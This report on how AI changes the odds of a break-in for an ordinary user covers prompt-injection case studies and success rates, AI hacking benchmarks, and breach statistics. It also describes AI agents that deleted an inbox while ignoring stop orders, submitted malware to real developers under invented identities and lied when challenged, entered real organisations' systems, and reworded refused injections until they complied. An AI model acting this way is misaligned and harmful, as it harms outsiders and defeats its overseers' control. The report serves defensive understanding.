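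An injection can outlast a conversation. In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent to keep in its memory a link to a shared set of rules, which the researcher could edit at any time. The agent refused about half of the instructions the researcher later planted there. The researcher reworded those, sometimes using the agent's own explanation, and the agent eventually complied with all of them. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked.

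The study shows that such failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for single examples and did not record every failed attempt. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which says that untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's chat channels, so the results are a poor guide to a carefully configured assistant. But any stranger can write to an email address, so an assistant that reads incoming mail can't fully follow that advice.

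The most serious breaches involved Kimi, while hackmyclaw ran on Claude, so the model may explain some of the difference between the two results. But the study wasn't designed to compare models, and its Claude agents also listed files, transferred data and ran commands for people who had no authority over them. That Claude guarded one forbidden file therefore doesn't show that it would refuse a stranger's harmless-looking request.

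### What repeated attempts do to the odds

Developers test their models against prompt injection and publish the success rates. The figures for Claude below come from Anthropic's system card, as reported by VentureBeat, and the others from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The two companies used different tests, so the table doesn't show whose model is safer.

| Model | Task | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
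|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extra safeguards | The same | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, computer use and other tools | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 15 | 8.5% |

The success rate for one attempt understates the chances of an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An injection that works 1% of the time would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

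Real attempts aren't independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts a success rate above 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but the measured rate was no higher than 78.6% after 200. Some of the tested situations must have been easy to attack, while in others almost every attack failed. For someone in Joan's position, sending the same kind of email again may achieve little, but an attacker who finds one weak situation can return to it.

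In OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files, the average success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that rates like these count successful attempts in a test and don't measure the probability of a real breach. A criminal's email may be much cruder than the test attacks, or it may be better suited to its target. The 8.5% figure, for instance, comes from attacks that the testing firm Gray Swan had collected by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had written them with that model in mind.

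OpenAI's test of dots is the closest to Joan's situation. The company put 334 ordinary emails and 166 attacks in each of 100 simulated inboxes, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, an AI attacker kept rewriting one email based on the assistant's previous response, and it failed in all 2,638 attempts. This is good evidence that an injection against a leading assistant is now difficult. However, the attacker was a version of GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used to train Astra to resist attacks, so Astra may be weaker against methods that GPT-Red doesn't use.

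Before the launch, human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the assistant's instructions and says this dealt with the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says some vulnerabilities remain, but that they generally take a lot of preparation to exploit and are often hard to reproduce.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

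An assistant's maker or owner can also limit the damage from a successful injection. They can require the user's confirmation before the assistant does anything consequential, such as paying someone. OpenAI gives its models a written policy on when to ask for confirmation. In simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases without the policy and 7.4% with it. For Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

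These tests measured mistakes in general rather than injections, and a written policy works only if the model follows it. In February, Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest changes to an inbox and wait for permission. Il Foglio reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages and kept going when told to stop, until Yue reached the computer and shut it down. No attacker was involved. A confirmation is more reliable if separate software holds the payment until the user taps a button, because the model then can't skip the step.

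Confirming actions takes the user's time and attention. If Joan's assistant asks her to confirm 40 times a day, she will probably start approving without reading, and an attacker then needs only the kind of careless approval that phishing already exploits. Some people turn confirmation off. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 and Gpt-5.6-Sol*, veganmosfet (2026) set coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI to run commands without asking, then requested a summary of a software project from each. Both downloaded and ran untrusted code that they hadn't properly inspected, which on someone's own laptop could give an attacker control of the machine. The result is little evidence of how the same assistants would behave with confirmation switched on.

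Another approach keeps text from strangers away from the part of the assistant that can act. A model with no tools could read each email and fill in a form with the sender, the date and the amount due. A separate program with permission to make payments would receive only the form, so instructions in the email could not reach it. Bankr's old rule of ignoring Grok was a crude version of this approach.

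This separation makes the assistant less flexible. A form with three fields can't convey a customer's question about whether larch is suitable for a shed, so the assistant could pay routine invoices but not answer most of Joan's mail. Every new kind of task would need a new form. The separation also doesn't guarantee that the form's contents are true, since a fraudulent invoice with a criminal's bank details would fit the same fields.

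The simplest limit is to give the assistant fewer permissions. Mohammed Aboul-Magd, a cybersecurity manager quoted by The National, advises people to grant an assistant only what it needs for a job. For payments, CryptoSlate recommends spending caps and lists of approved recipients, enforced by code outside the model. Either measure could have reduced or stopped the Bankr transfer, even if both AI systems had behaved as they did.

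Narrow permissions reduce an assistant's usefulness more directly than the other limits do. A list of approved recipients suits someone who pays the same five bills every month, but Joan would have to add new customers every day. A spending cap low enough to make theft unattractive might not cover a load of timber. She could let the assistant read her mail and draft replies but not send them. This would save her less time, but an injected command could do almost nothing. An attacker could still try to plant a false phone number or payment request in the assistant's summary, where Joan might trust it more than in a stranger's email.

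## What tests of AI hacking ability show

An attacker who fails with Joan's assistant can still use an AI agent to look for a flaw, a credential or a person to persuade. AI developers and governments test how well agents do this work. Scores have risen so fast that OpenAI retired two older hacking tests in 2026 because they had become too easy. But a high score means little for Joan unless we know what the testers gave the AI at the start, because starting with a browser's source code is a different problem from starting with her phone number.

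### Four kinds of test

In a puzzle challenge, often called "capture the flag", testers hide a piece of text in a small system with a deliberate weakness, and the AI has to retrieve it. In other tests, they give the AI a known flaw and ask it to write an exploit, or give it a program and ask it to find an unknown flaw. In the most elaborate tests, they connect the AI to a simulated company network and give it a goal, such as taking over an administrator's account.

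The table gives a recent example of each. Irregular ran the puzzles, and OpenAI ran both tests on flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the simulated network, called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network.

| Design | Example | What the AI had at the start | Defenders and users | Budget | Latest score |
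|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Atomic Challenges | A narrow, well-defined task | None described | Not stated | GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 |
| Known flaw | ExploitBench | The flawed code, the fix and a short description | None | Five attempts per flaw | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% |
| New flaw | OpenAI's browser test | Source code, working copies and analysis tools | None | Up to 64 helper agents, 41 hours in all | GPT-6 Astra broke out of the browser |
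| Simulated network | Zero Energy | A connection to the network, but no credentials | Automated protection, no staff or users | Median of $168 per run | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs |

In none of these tests did the AI start with facts about a person, and none included anyone it could deceive.

Puzzles are the least like a real attack, because the AI can count on there being a solution, while a real target may have no flaw that an attacker can exploit. Puzzles are useful for comparing models on separate skills. On Irregular's puzzles, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, which means avoiding detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. The set has only 22 puzzles, so these figures are rough. Still, an attacker who breaks in easily but is easy to detect will have trouble at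 any company that monitors its systems.

### From known flaws to new ones

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI gave Astra the flawed code and the fix for each one. This is a fairly realistic starting point for an attack on people who haven't updated Chrome, since V8's code and fixes are public.

Astra scored 100%, but it may still have failed some attempts, because a model gets full marks for a flaw if any one of its five attempts ends with the attacker's code running. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Some of Astra's success may also have come from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had received, recalled a different published flaw and used that one.

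OpenAI therefore put together a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. A V8 exploit alone still leaves the attacker inside the browser's sandbox.

Another test, ExploitGym, has 869 known flaws in browsers, the Linux kernel and other programs. Astra exploited 42.4% of them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by the test's creators that only 60–70% of the flaws let an attacker run code at all. If that holds for the version of the test OpenAI used, Astra exploited roughly two thirds of the flaws it could have.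 Epoch AI also notes that the test switches off standard protections, so real targets would be harder.

In OpenAI's browser test, Astra had to find the flaws itself. Experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it had built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened an HTML file, the format used for web pages. The experts noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

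This is the strongest test result so far for someone in Joan's position. If she used that browser before the fix, a stranger with the exploit would only have had to get her to open a page. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers but hasn't named the browser or said what the search cost.

OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected ("hardened") systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Irregular's results on FrontierCyber, the test on real products, are more mixed. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI may have given the model more time.

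| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular based the difficulty levels on predictions, but both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones. People evidently can't yet reliably predict which targets an AI will find difficult, which makes it harder to decide what to protect first. One of Astra's successes let someone who hadn't signed in read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. A flaw like that could expose Joan's records at several companies at once, whatever phone she carries.

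### How much Mythos changed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI combined the results of about 15 tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out soon afterwards, was two or three months ahead.

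Part of the dispute came from confusion over which version of Mythos Preview was tested. Some testers had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one.

Most tests in the index measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Anthropic reports that every language model run on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but that only models since Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) made any progress towards a usable exploit inside V8's own sandbox. Triggering a flaw may only crash the program, so an attacker needs a usable exploit to turn the flaw into an entry point.

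Epoch AI found it much harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, because the existing tests of that skill no longer left room for higher scores. It looked instead at 21 organisations that had used the model on their own software. The number of serious flaws they published was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, and a much larger search would have found more flaws even with an older model.

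The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, is a better comparison because its maintainers had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that in practice Mythos Preview probably improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

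That gain may be more useful than it sounds, because an attacker with a list of 500 suspected flaws would otherwise have to check each one by hand.

Later results suggest that models have also become better at finding flaws. OpenAI gave its models the source code of 22 programs similar to ones it uses internally. Astra got into 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol into one, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Both models were tested on the same programs, which removes part of the difficulty Epoch AI had with spending, but success still required exploiting a flaw as well as finding it.

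Anthropic's later models have improved more gradually. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, released in June, as modestly better than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 on its internal hacking tests. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, allows a rough comparison with OpenAI's models. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of its attempts, Mythos 5 in 37% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 59%. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI in June that scores from different developers were comparable, but Astra had not yet been tested.

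### Inside a simulated company

AISI's best-known simulated network is The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that the stronger version of the model also completed a second network, Cooling Tower.

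| Network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on December 1, has no deliberately planted weaknesses. It encrypts or signs its internal traffic, reserves a separate computer for administrators' work, and runs software that blocks suspicious programs. The AI had to obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator of the research department's systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five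 months building the network and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

The five hours in that headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A typical run took about 15 hours. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, took almost 43 hours and cost $429.

The model started closer to its goal than AISI had intended, although Engadget also says it "broke in". A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this "assumed compromise" and saying that a real attacker would still have to get initial access. Zero Energy is therefore very good evidence of what an AI can do inside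 a well-built network, but almost no evidence of how it would get in. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

The network also had no security staff to respond to alarms, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, both of which made the attack easier. But there were no employees or forgotten old machines, which attackers often exploit, and their absence probably made the attack harder. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He adds that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably get into any hardened organisation, or that it could avoid a capable security team.

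The low price of a run is the alarming part for Calder Timber. A criminal who paid a broker the usual $700 or so for an employee's account would have spent over four times as much on getting in as AISI spent on a typical run. But AISI had disabled the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI builds into the public version of the model, so a criminal couldn't simply buy the same service.

A criminal can get around that by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the model itself, and running it without safeguards. AISI found in the summer that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. They were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got the least far of the three. If the gap stays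 the same, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra could become available between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the past gap doesn't tell us whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

### Nineteen actions on the real internet

AISI also gathered evidence by accident in late July 2026, when it was comparing two simulated networks and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't independent, because some agents left messages and tools online that later ones found and used.

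In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the public software site GitHub and found a project that it apparently took to be related to its task. It looked up the project's maintainers, submitted a change that contained malware, and then created false identities to vouch for the change. *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (Cimpanu, 2026) lists the other actions, which included emailing malware to two people. Most of what the agents attempted fits the entry points described earlier.

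| What an agent did | What it was trying to get |
|---|---|
| Submitted malware as a bug fix and had invented reviewers praise it | The maintainer's approval |
| Emailed malware to two people | The approval of whoever opened it |
| Hid instructions in a bug report for AI coding assistants | Approval by software acting for a user |
| Used an access token that another agent had left behind | A credential |

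AISI found no harm from any of the attempts. A maintainer refused the change, and another GitHub user warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this and, using a second account, claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent also replaced the malware with a new version while claiming to have corrected an innocent mistake.

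One unsuccessful attempt came close to succeeding. Someone who suspected the code ran it in an isolated environment to see what it did, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, as shown in a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026). The malware worked, but on a person who had taken a precaution that Joan could not, since she has no spare computer for opening suspicious files. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

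This is the closest recorded case to an AI agent, without human direction, choosing a real, unsuspecting person, researching them through public sources and trying to get malware onto their computer. There were only a handful of attempts. The targets routinely review strangers' code, so they may have been harder to fool than most people. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that the people were real, but the agent's messages would have been the same either way.

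The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. In others, the agent had everything it needed and attacked outsiders anyway. Cimpanu finds AISI's surprise odd, since these models learned from large numbers of reports in which professional testers deceive employees. The unusual conditions matter less for judging what an attacker could do with such a model, because an attacker would ask for this behaviour.

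### Agents in other organisations' systems

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had got into real organisations' systems, mostly during security tests. The table shows the entry point where it was reported.

| Developer | Whose systems | Entry point |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Three unnamed companies | Guessed passwords and exposed credentials |
| Meta | One unnamed company | A software flaw |
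| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Not given in *Path to Astra* |
| OpenAI | Services Australia, a government agency | Not given in press reports of the disclosure |

In the clearest case, Google's Gemini models entered the three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, and stopped after identifying the companies as real, according to Ganjoo in *AI and cybersecurity weekly*. These frontier models got in the same way as the criminal who attacked the Fortinet firewalls, by trying passwords that the owners should have changed.

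Scientific American reports that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, was also taking one of Irregular's tests when it exploited a flaw at another company. Neither Meta nor Google has named the organisations, so outsiders can't check how well protected they were.

In the Australian case, the agents were not being tested on hacking. In June, OpenAI's agents were collecting information for a research project when they entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. They read files that were not public and wrote some of their own to the server. Australia's prime minister said the agents had not seen any personal information. OpenAI told the authorities on September 10, twelve weeks after the agents entered the site.

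Anthropic has identified four incidents, all in tests that one outside partner had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude then reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access and found no other case as serious. These figures don't give a success rate, because hardly any of those agents would have been trying to attack a real organisation. The other developers' disclosures don't include a usable count of attempts either, so they show that agents can get into real systems but not how often they fail.

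All of these targets were organisations with systems that anyone on the internet could reach. None of the disclosures describes an agent getting into a private person's phone or laptop.

### The test that is missing

No public test appears to measure what a stranger could do to Joan. In such a test, researchers would give an AI agent only the public details of ordinary volunteers and count how many of their fully updated phones it took over. Existing evidence covers parts of this question.

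| Evidence | Began with public details | Involved real people | Used an up-to-date phone | Measured control of a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's phone challenge | No, with an installed app | No | Yes | No, only changes to text messages |
| OpenAI's browser test | No, with source code | No | Not stated | Yes |
| University phishing experiments | Yes | Yes | No | No, only clicks |
| AISI's incident | Yes, found by the agent | Yes, without their consent | No | Once, in an isolated environment |

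Even together, these rows don't show that one agent can combine the skills tested. The same agent could in principle write a good email and find a browser flaw in 41 hours, but nobody has published a test in which one agent did both and also had to guess which browser the target used. WeWorm came close on the technical side, although people worked on it alongside the AI and the caller had to be on the victim's friend list.

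Some of the obstacles are ethical. Joan could agree to take part, but the agent might write to her colleagues, impersonate her to her mobile operator or break into a supplier, none of whom would have agreed. AISI's incident shows that this risk is realistic. If the testers forbade such methods, they would be measuring a weaker attacker than the real one. Volunteers would also expect an attack, which would make them more careful than usual.

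The test would also have to be large. Suppose an agent attacked 100 volunteers and failed every time. The true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, because an attack that works 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 volunteers and no successes. A rate that low would pose little risk to Joan, but an attacker who tried a million phone numbers could expect to compromise up to 1,000 phones.

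Testers could measure how well an AI agent carries out zero-click attacks, which need no action from the phone's user, without involving anyone else. They could buy current phones, register them to invented owners, give the agent only the phone numbers and see whether it got in. The agent would have no friends or help desks to deceive. The test would leave out attacks that rely on the user approving access, which may be easier.

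## How often each entry point is used, and against whom

Nobody has published a test of how often an AI agent could get into a phone like Joan's, but several security companies count how attackers get into organisations. The best-known count is Verizon's. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that software flaws were the entry point in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, and credential abuse in 13%. It was the first time in the study's 19 years that flaws ranked above stolen credentials. In Mandiant's count, by contrast, exploits have been the most common entry point for six years in a row, according to Kutscher.

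Cisco Talos, the security research unit of the network equipment maker Cisco, publishes a count of entry points every quarter, and the results vary considerably. Software flaws ranked first in the summer of 2025, largely because of one wave of attacks on SharePoint, a Microsoft product for sharing documents at work (Cisco Talos, *IR trends Q3 2025*, 2025), and again in the following quarter (Cisco Talos, *IR trends Q4 2025*). Phishing has ranked first in the three counts since then (Cisco Talos, *IR trends Q1 2026*, 2026; Cisco Talos, *IR trends Q2 2026*, 2026; Johnson, *IR trends Q3 2026*, 2026). IntelFusions' *Ransomware share of Talos IR cases climbs to 27%* (2026) gives exact figures for the latest count. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), from a security firm that belongs to an insurer, covers the same quarter but counts entry points for ransomware cases only.

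"Pretexting" in the table is Verizon's term for deceiving someone in a live exchange, such as a phone call.

| Who counted | Period | Cases | Main ways in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | 19,905 breaches, excluding errors and misuse | Flaws 31%, phishing 16%, credentials 13%, pretexting 6% |
| Mandiant | 2025 | Intrusions it investigated | Exploits 32%, voice phishing 11%, another group's earlier break-in 10%, email phishing 6% |
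| Mandiant | 2025 | Cloud systems only | Voice phishing 23%, stolen credentials 16%, exploits 6% |
| Cisco Talos | July to September 2025 | Clients' incidents | Flaws over 60% |
| Cisco Talos | October to December 2025 | Clients' incidents | Flaws nearly 40%, phishing second |
| Cisco Talos | January to March 2026 | Clients' incidents | Phishing over a third, credentials 24%, flaws 18% |
| Cisco Talos | April to June 2026 | Clients' incidents | Phishing over half |
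| Cisco Talos | July to September 2026 | Clients' incidents | Phishing 37%, flaws 33% |
| Beazley Security | July to September 2026 | Ransomware cases | Credentials 47%, flaws 28%, malware (mostly ClickFix) 19% |

### Why the rankings disagree

Suppose a caller claims to be from Calder Timber's IT department and talks Joan into starting a remote-help session. Talos would file the case under phishing, Mandiant under voice phishing, and Verizon under pretexting, the label it uses, according to TechTarget, when someone is on the other end of the line. Before its 2026 report, Verizon counted pretexting together with credential abuse, so part of the fall in credential abuse to 13% comes from this change in categories.

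Merging categories can reverse the ranking. Push Security points out that phishing, credential abuse and pretexting are all attacks on people's identities. Together they make up 35% of Verizon's cases, more than the 31% for flaws. Push Security has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells protection against such attacks, but the arithmetic is right. Sophos (2026) similarly groups guessed passwords, phishing and other misuse of credentials, and finds that they dominate.

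Attackers also often use credentials later in an attack, so the 13% of breaches that began with credential abuse understates its importance. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 39% of the breaches involved it at some stage.

The companies also draw on different cases, as Verizon combines those from police forces, incident response firms and national response teams around the world, while Mandiant and Talos see only the organisations that call them in. Exploits are rare in Mandiant's cloud cases, probably because cloud providers patch most of the software, which makes customers' accounts the easier way in.

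Verizon, Talos and Beazley Security calculate their shares from cases where someone could work out how the attacker got in, which isn't always possible. In spring 2026, 42% of Talos's cases involved inadequate logs, the records of what happened on a system, and some important servers had kept theirs for only a few hours. The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. A phishing email may sit in the victim's mailbox for months, whereas firewalls and similar devices store very little. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, by which time many companies would have deleted the logs from the first day. The counts may therefore understate how often attackers get in through flaws.

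Some of the differences are probably due to chance. For early 2026, Talos lists about four cases that began with valid accounts and three that began with exploited public-facing software. If its figures of 24% and 18% are based on these cases, there were about 17 cases in total, and each accounts for almost six percentage points.

### Private people are mostly missing

If an attacker got into Joan's personal phone, she probably wouldn't hire an incident response firm, so her case wouldn't appear in any of these counts. The available figures for private people measure other things. iVerify's estimate of about one spyware infection per 1,000 monitored iPhones and iPads, mentioned earlier, doesn't cover how the spyware got in. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 193,407 complaints about phishing or spoofing in 2024 and 982 about SIM swaps. But complaint counts can include messages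 that didn't fool the recipient, and they omit spyware that victims haven't noticed. Figures like these can't be used to determine whether a flaw, a credential or an approval is the most likely way into Joan's phone.

In companies' phishing tests, the median rate at which employees fell for voice and text messages was 40% higher than for email, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026). At that ratio, if an email fooled 5% of its readers, a text would fool 7%. The finding probably applies to Joan as well, and the stranger has her number, so they can text her instead of emailing.

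### Whether AI has moved the numbers

AI probably explains little of the rise in Verizon's figure for flaws as an entry point. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) acknowledges that the data predates the latest frontier models. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* attributes the rise to slow patching. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

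According to Security Point Break, they fixed about 30% more instances than the year before, but the number of instances had grown by 78%, to 527 million. An instance is one flaw on one system.

The 2026 figures are more likely to show an effect of AI. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Most of the growth seems to have come from n-days, and Google thinks AI may have made these easier to exploit. In Beazley Security's ransomware cases, the share that began with an exploited service rose from 14% in the second quarter to 28% in the third. Talos's share for flaws also rose, from 18% in the first quarter to 33% in the third.

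These are separate groups of investigators, and the rise fits what happened to PaperCut's customers in the same months. But the SharePoint wave pushed Talos's share much higher in 2025, before attackers had the tools of 2026, so a rise alone is weak evidence that AI caused it.

Monthly disclosures of flaws doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740, but Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. When attackers do exploit a flaw, they can move quickly. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within the week.

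### From "not the year" to "the first time"

Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* contrasts Mandiant's view in March 2026 with Google's report in November. Mandiant said that 2025 was not the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, while Google reported the first attacks it had seen without a person involved. Mandiant is part of Google, so Google seems to have changed its mind in eight months.

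The two statements are compatible because Kutscher was describing what caused most of a year's breaches, while Google was describing one system, exploit_agent, on one exposed server. The change was also recent. In early September, Google had still not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

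The entry points stayed the same, but the amount of human work and the time an attack took changed. In the November report, as quoted by Help Net Security, Google wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and gave compromised credentials and unpatched systems as examples. India's cybersecurity agency reached a similar conclusion in October and added that criminals with AI hacking kits had cut the time between break-in and damage from days to a few hours.

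Mandiant's judgement about 2025 may also understate the role of AI, because investigators can count AI only when it leaves traces, and an email written by a language model looks much like any other. In early 2026, Talos documented a named AI tool in a phishing case for the first time. The attackers had used Softr, which builds websites from written requests, to make a fake sign-in page. Talos has moderate confidence that criminals had been using Softr since 2023.

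### What attackers ask AI for

AI companies can see some of what investigators miss, because they have records of users' requests. In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that the typical account sought help with 16 techniques. Apart from developing tools, the most common requests were for ways to disguise malicious code (65% of accounts), collect data from a compromised computer (56%) and disable defences (55%).

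Between the first and second halves of the year, requests for help with developing tools fell by 12% and requests for help with phishing fell by about 9%, while requests for help with finding accounts inside a system rose by about 9%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The rating reflects how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack would have worked.

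Verizon's report analyzes 793 accounts, also from Anthropic and from almost the same period. The two studies probably share most of their data, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Verizon also compared the requests with existing malware. Most of these attackers wanted help with methods that defenders already knew. The median technique appeared in 55 known malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique found in one program or none.

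Phishing made up 44% of the techniques attackers asked about for getting in, according to theCUBE Research, but only 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data began with it. Language models are good at writing messages, which may explain the difference. However, the 44% is a share of requests, and many of the resulting emails may have failed.

Phishing may be even more common than these records suggest, because both studies cover only accounts that Anthropic caught. A request for a polite payment reminder is harder to recognise as malicious than a request for ransomware, even if the sender plans to pose as Calder Timber. About 80% of the 832 accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the sample may also lean towards technical projects.

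Attackers who use other companies' models aren't included, though they may be the majority in some kinds of attack. The FBI examined how attackers had set up ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit, and found that they most often chose cheap Chinese models.

### What the people supplied

Anthropic gave the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign its maximum risk score of 100. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries.

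According to Anthropic's original account of the campaign, from November 2025, people chose about 30 organisations as targets and built the system around the model, including a way past its safeguards. They then stepped in at a few points, for instance to approve the move from scouting to attacking. The agent looked for flaws in internet-facing systems, wrote exploits for them and tested the credentials it collected inside. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the agent sometimes reported credentials that didn't work.

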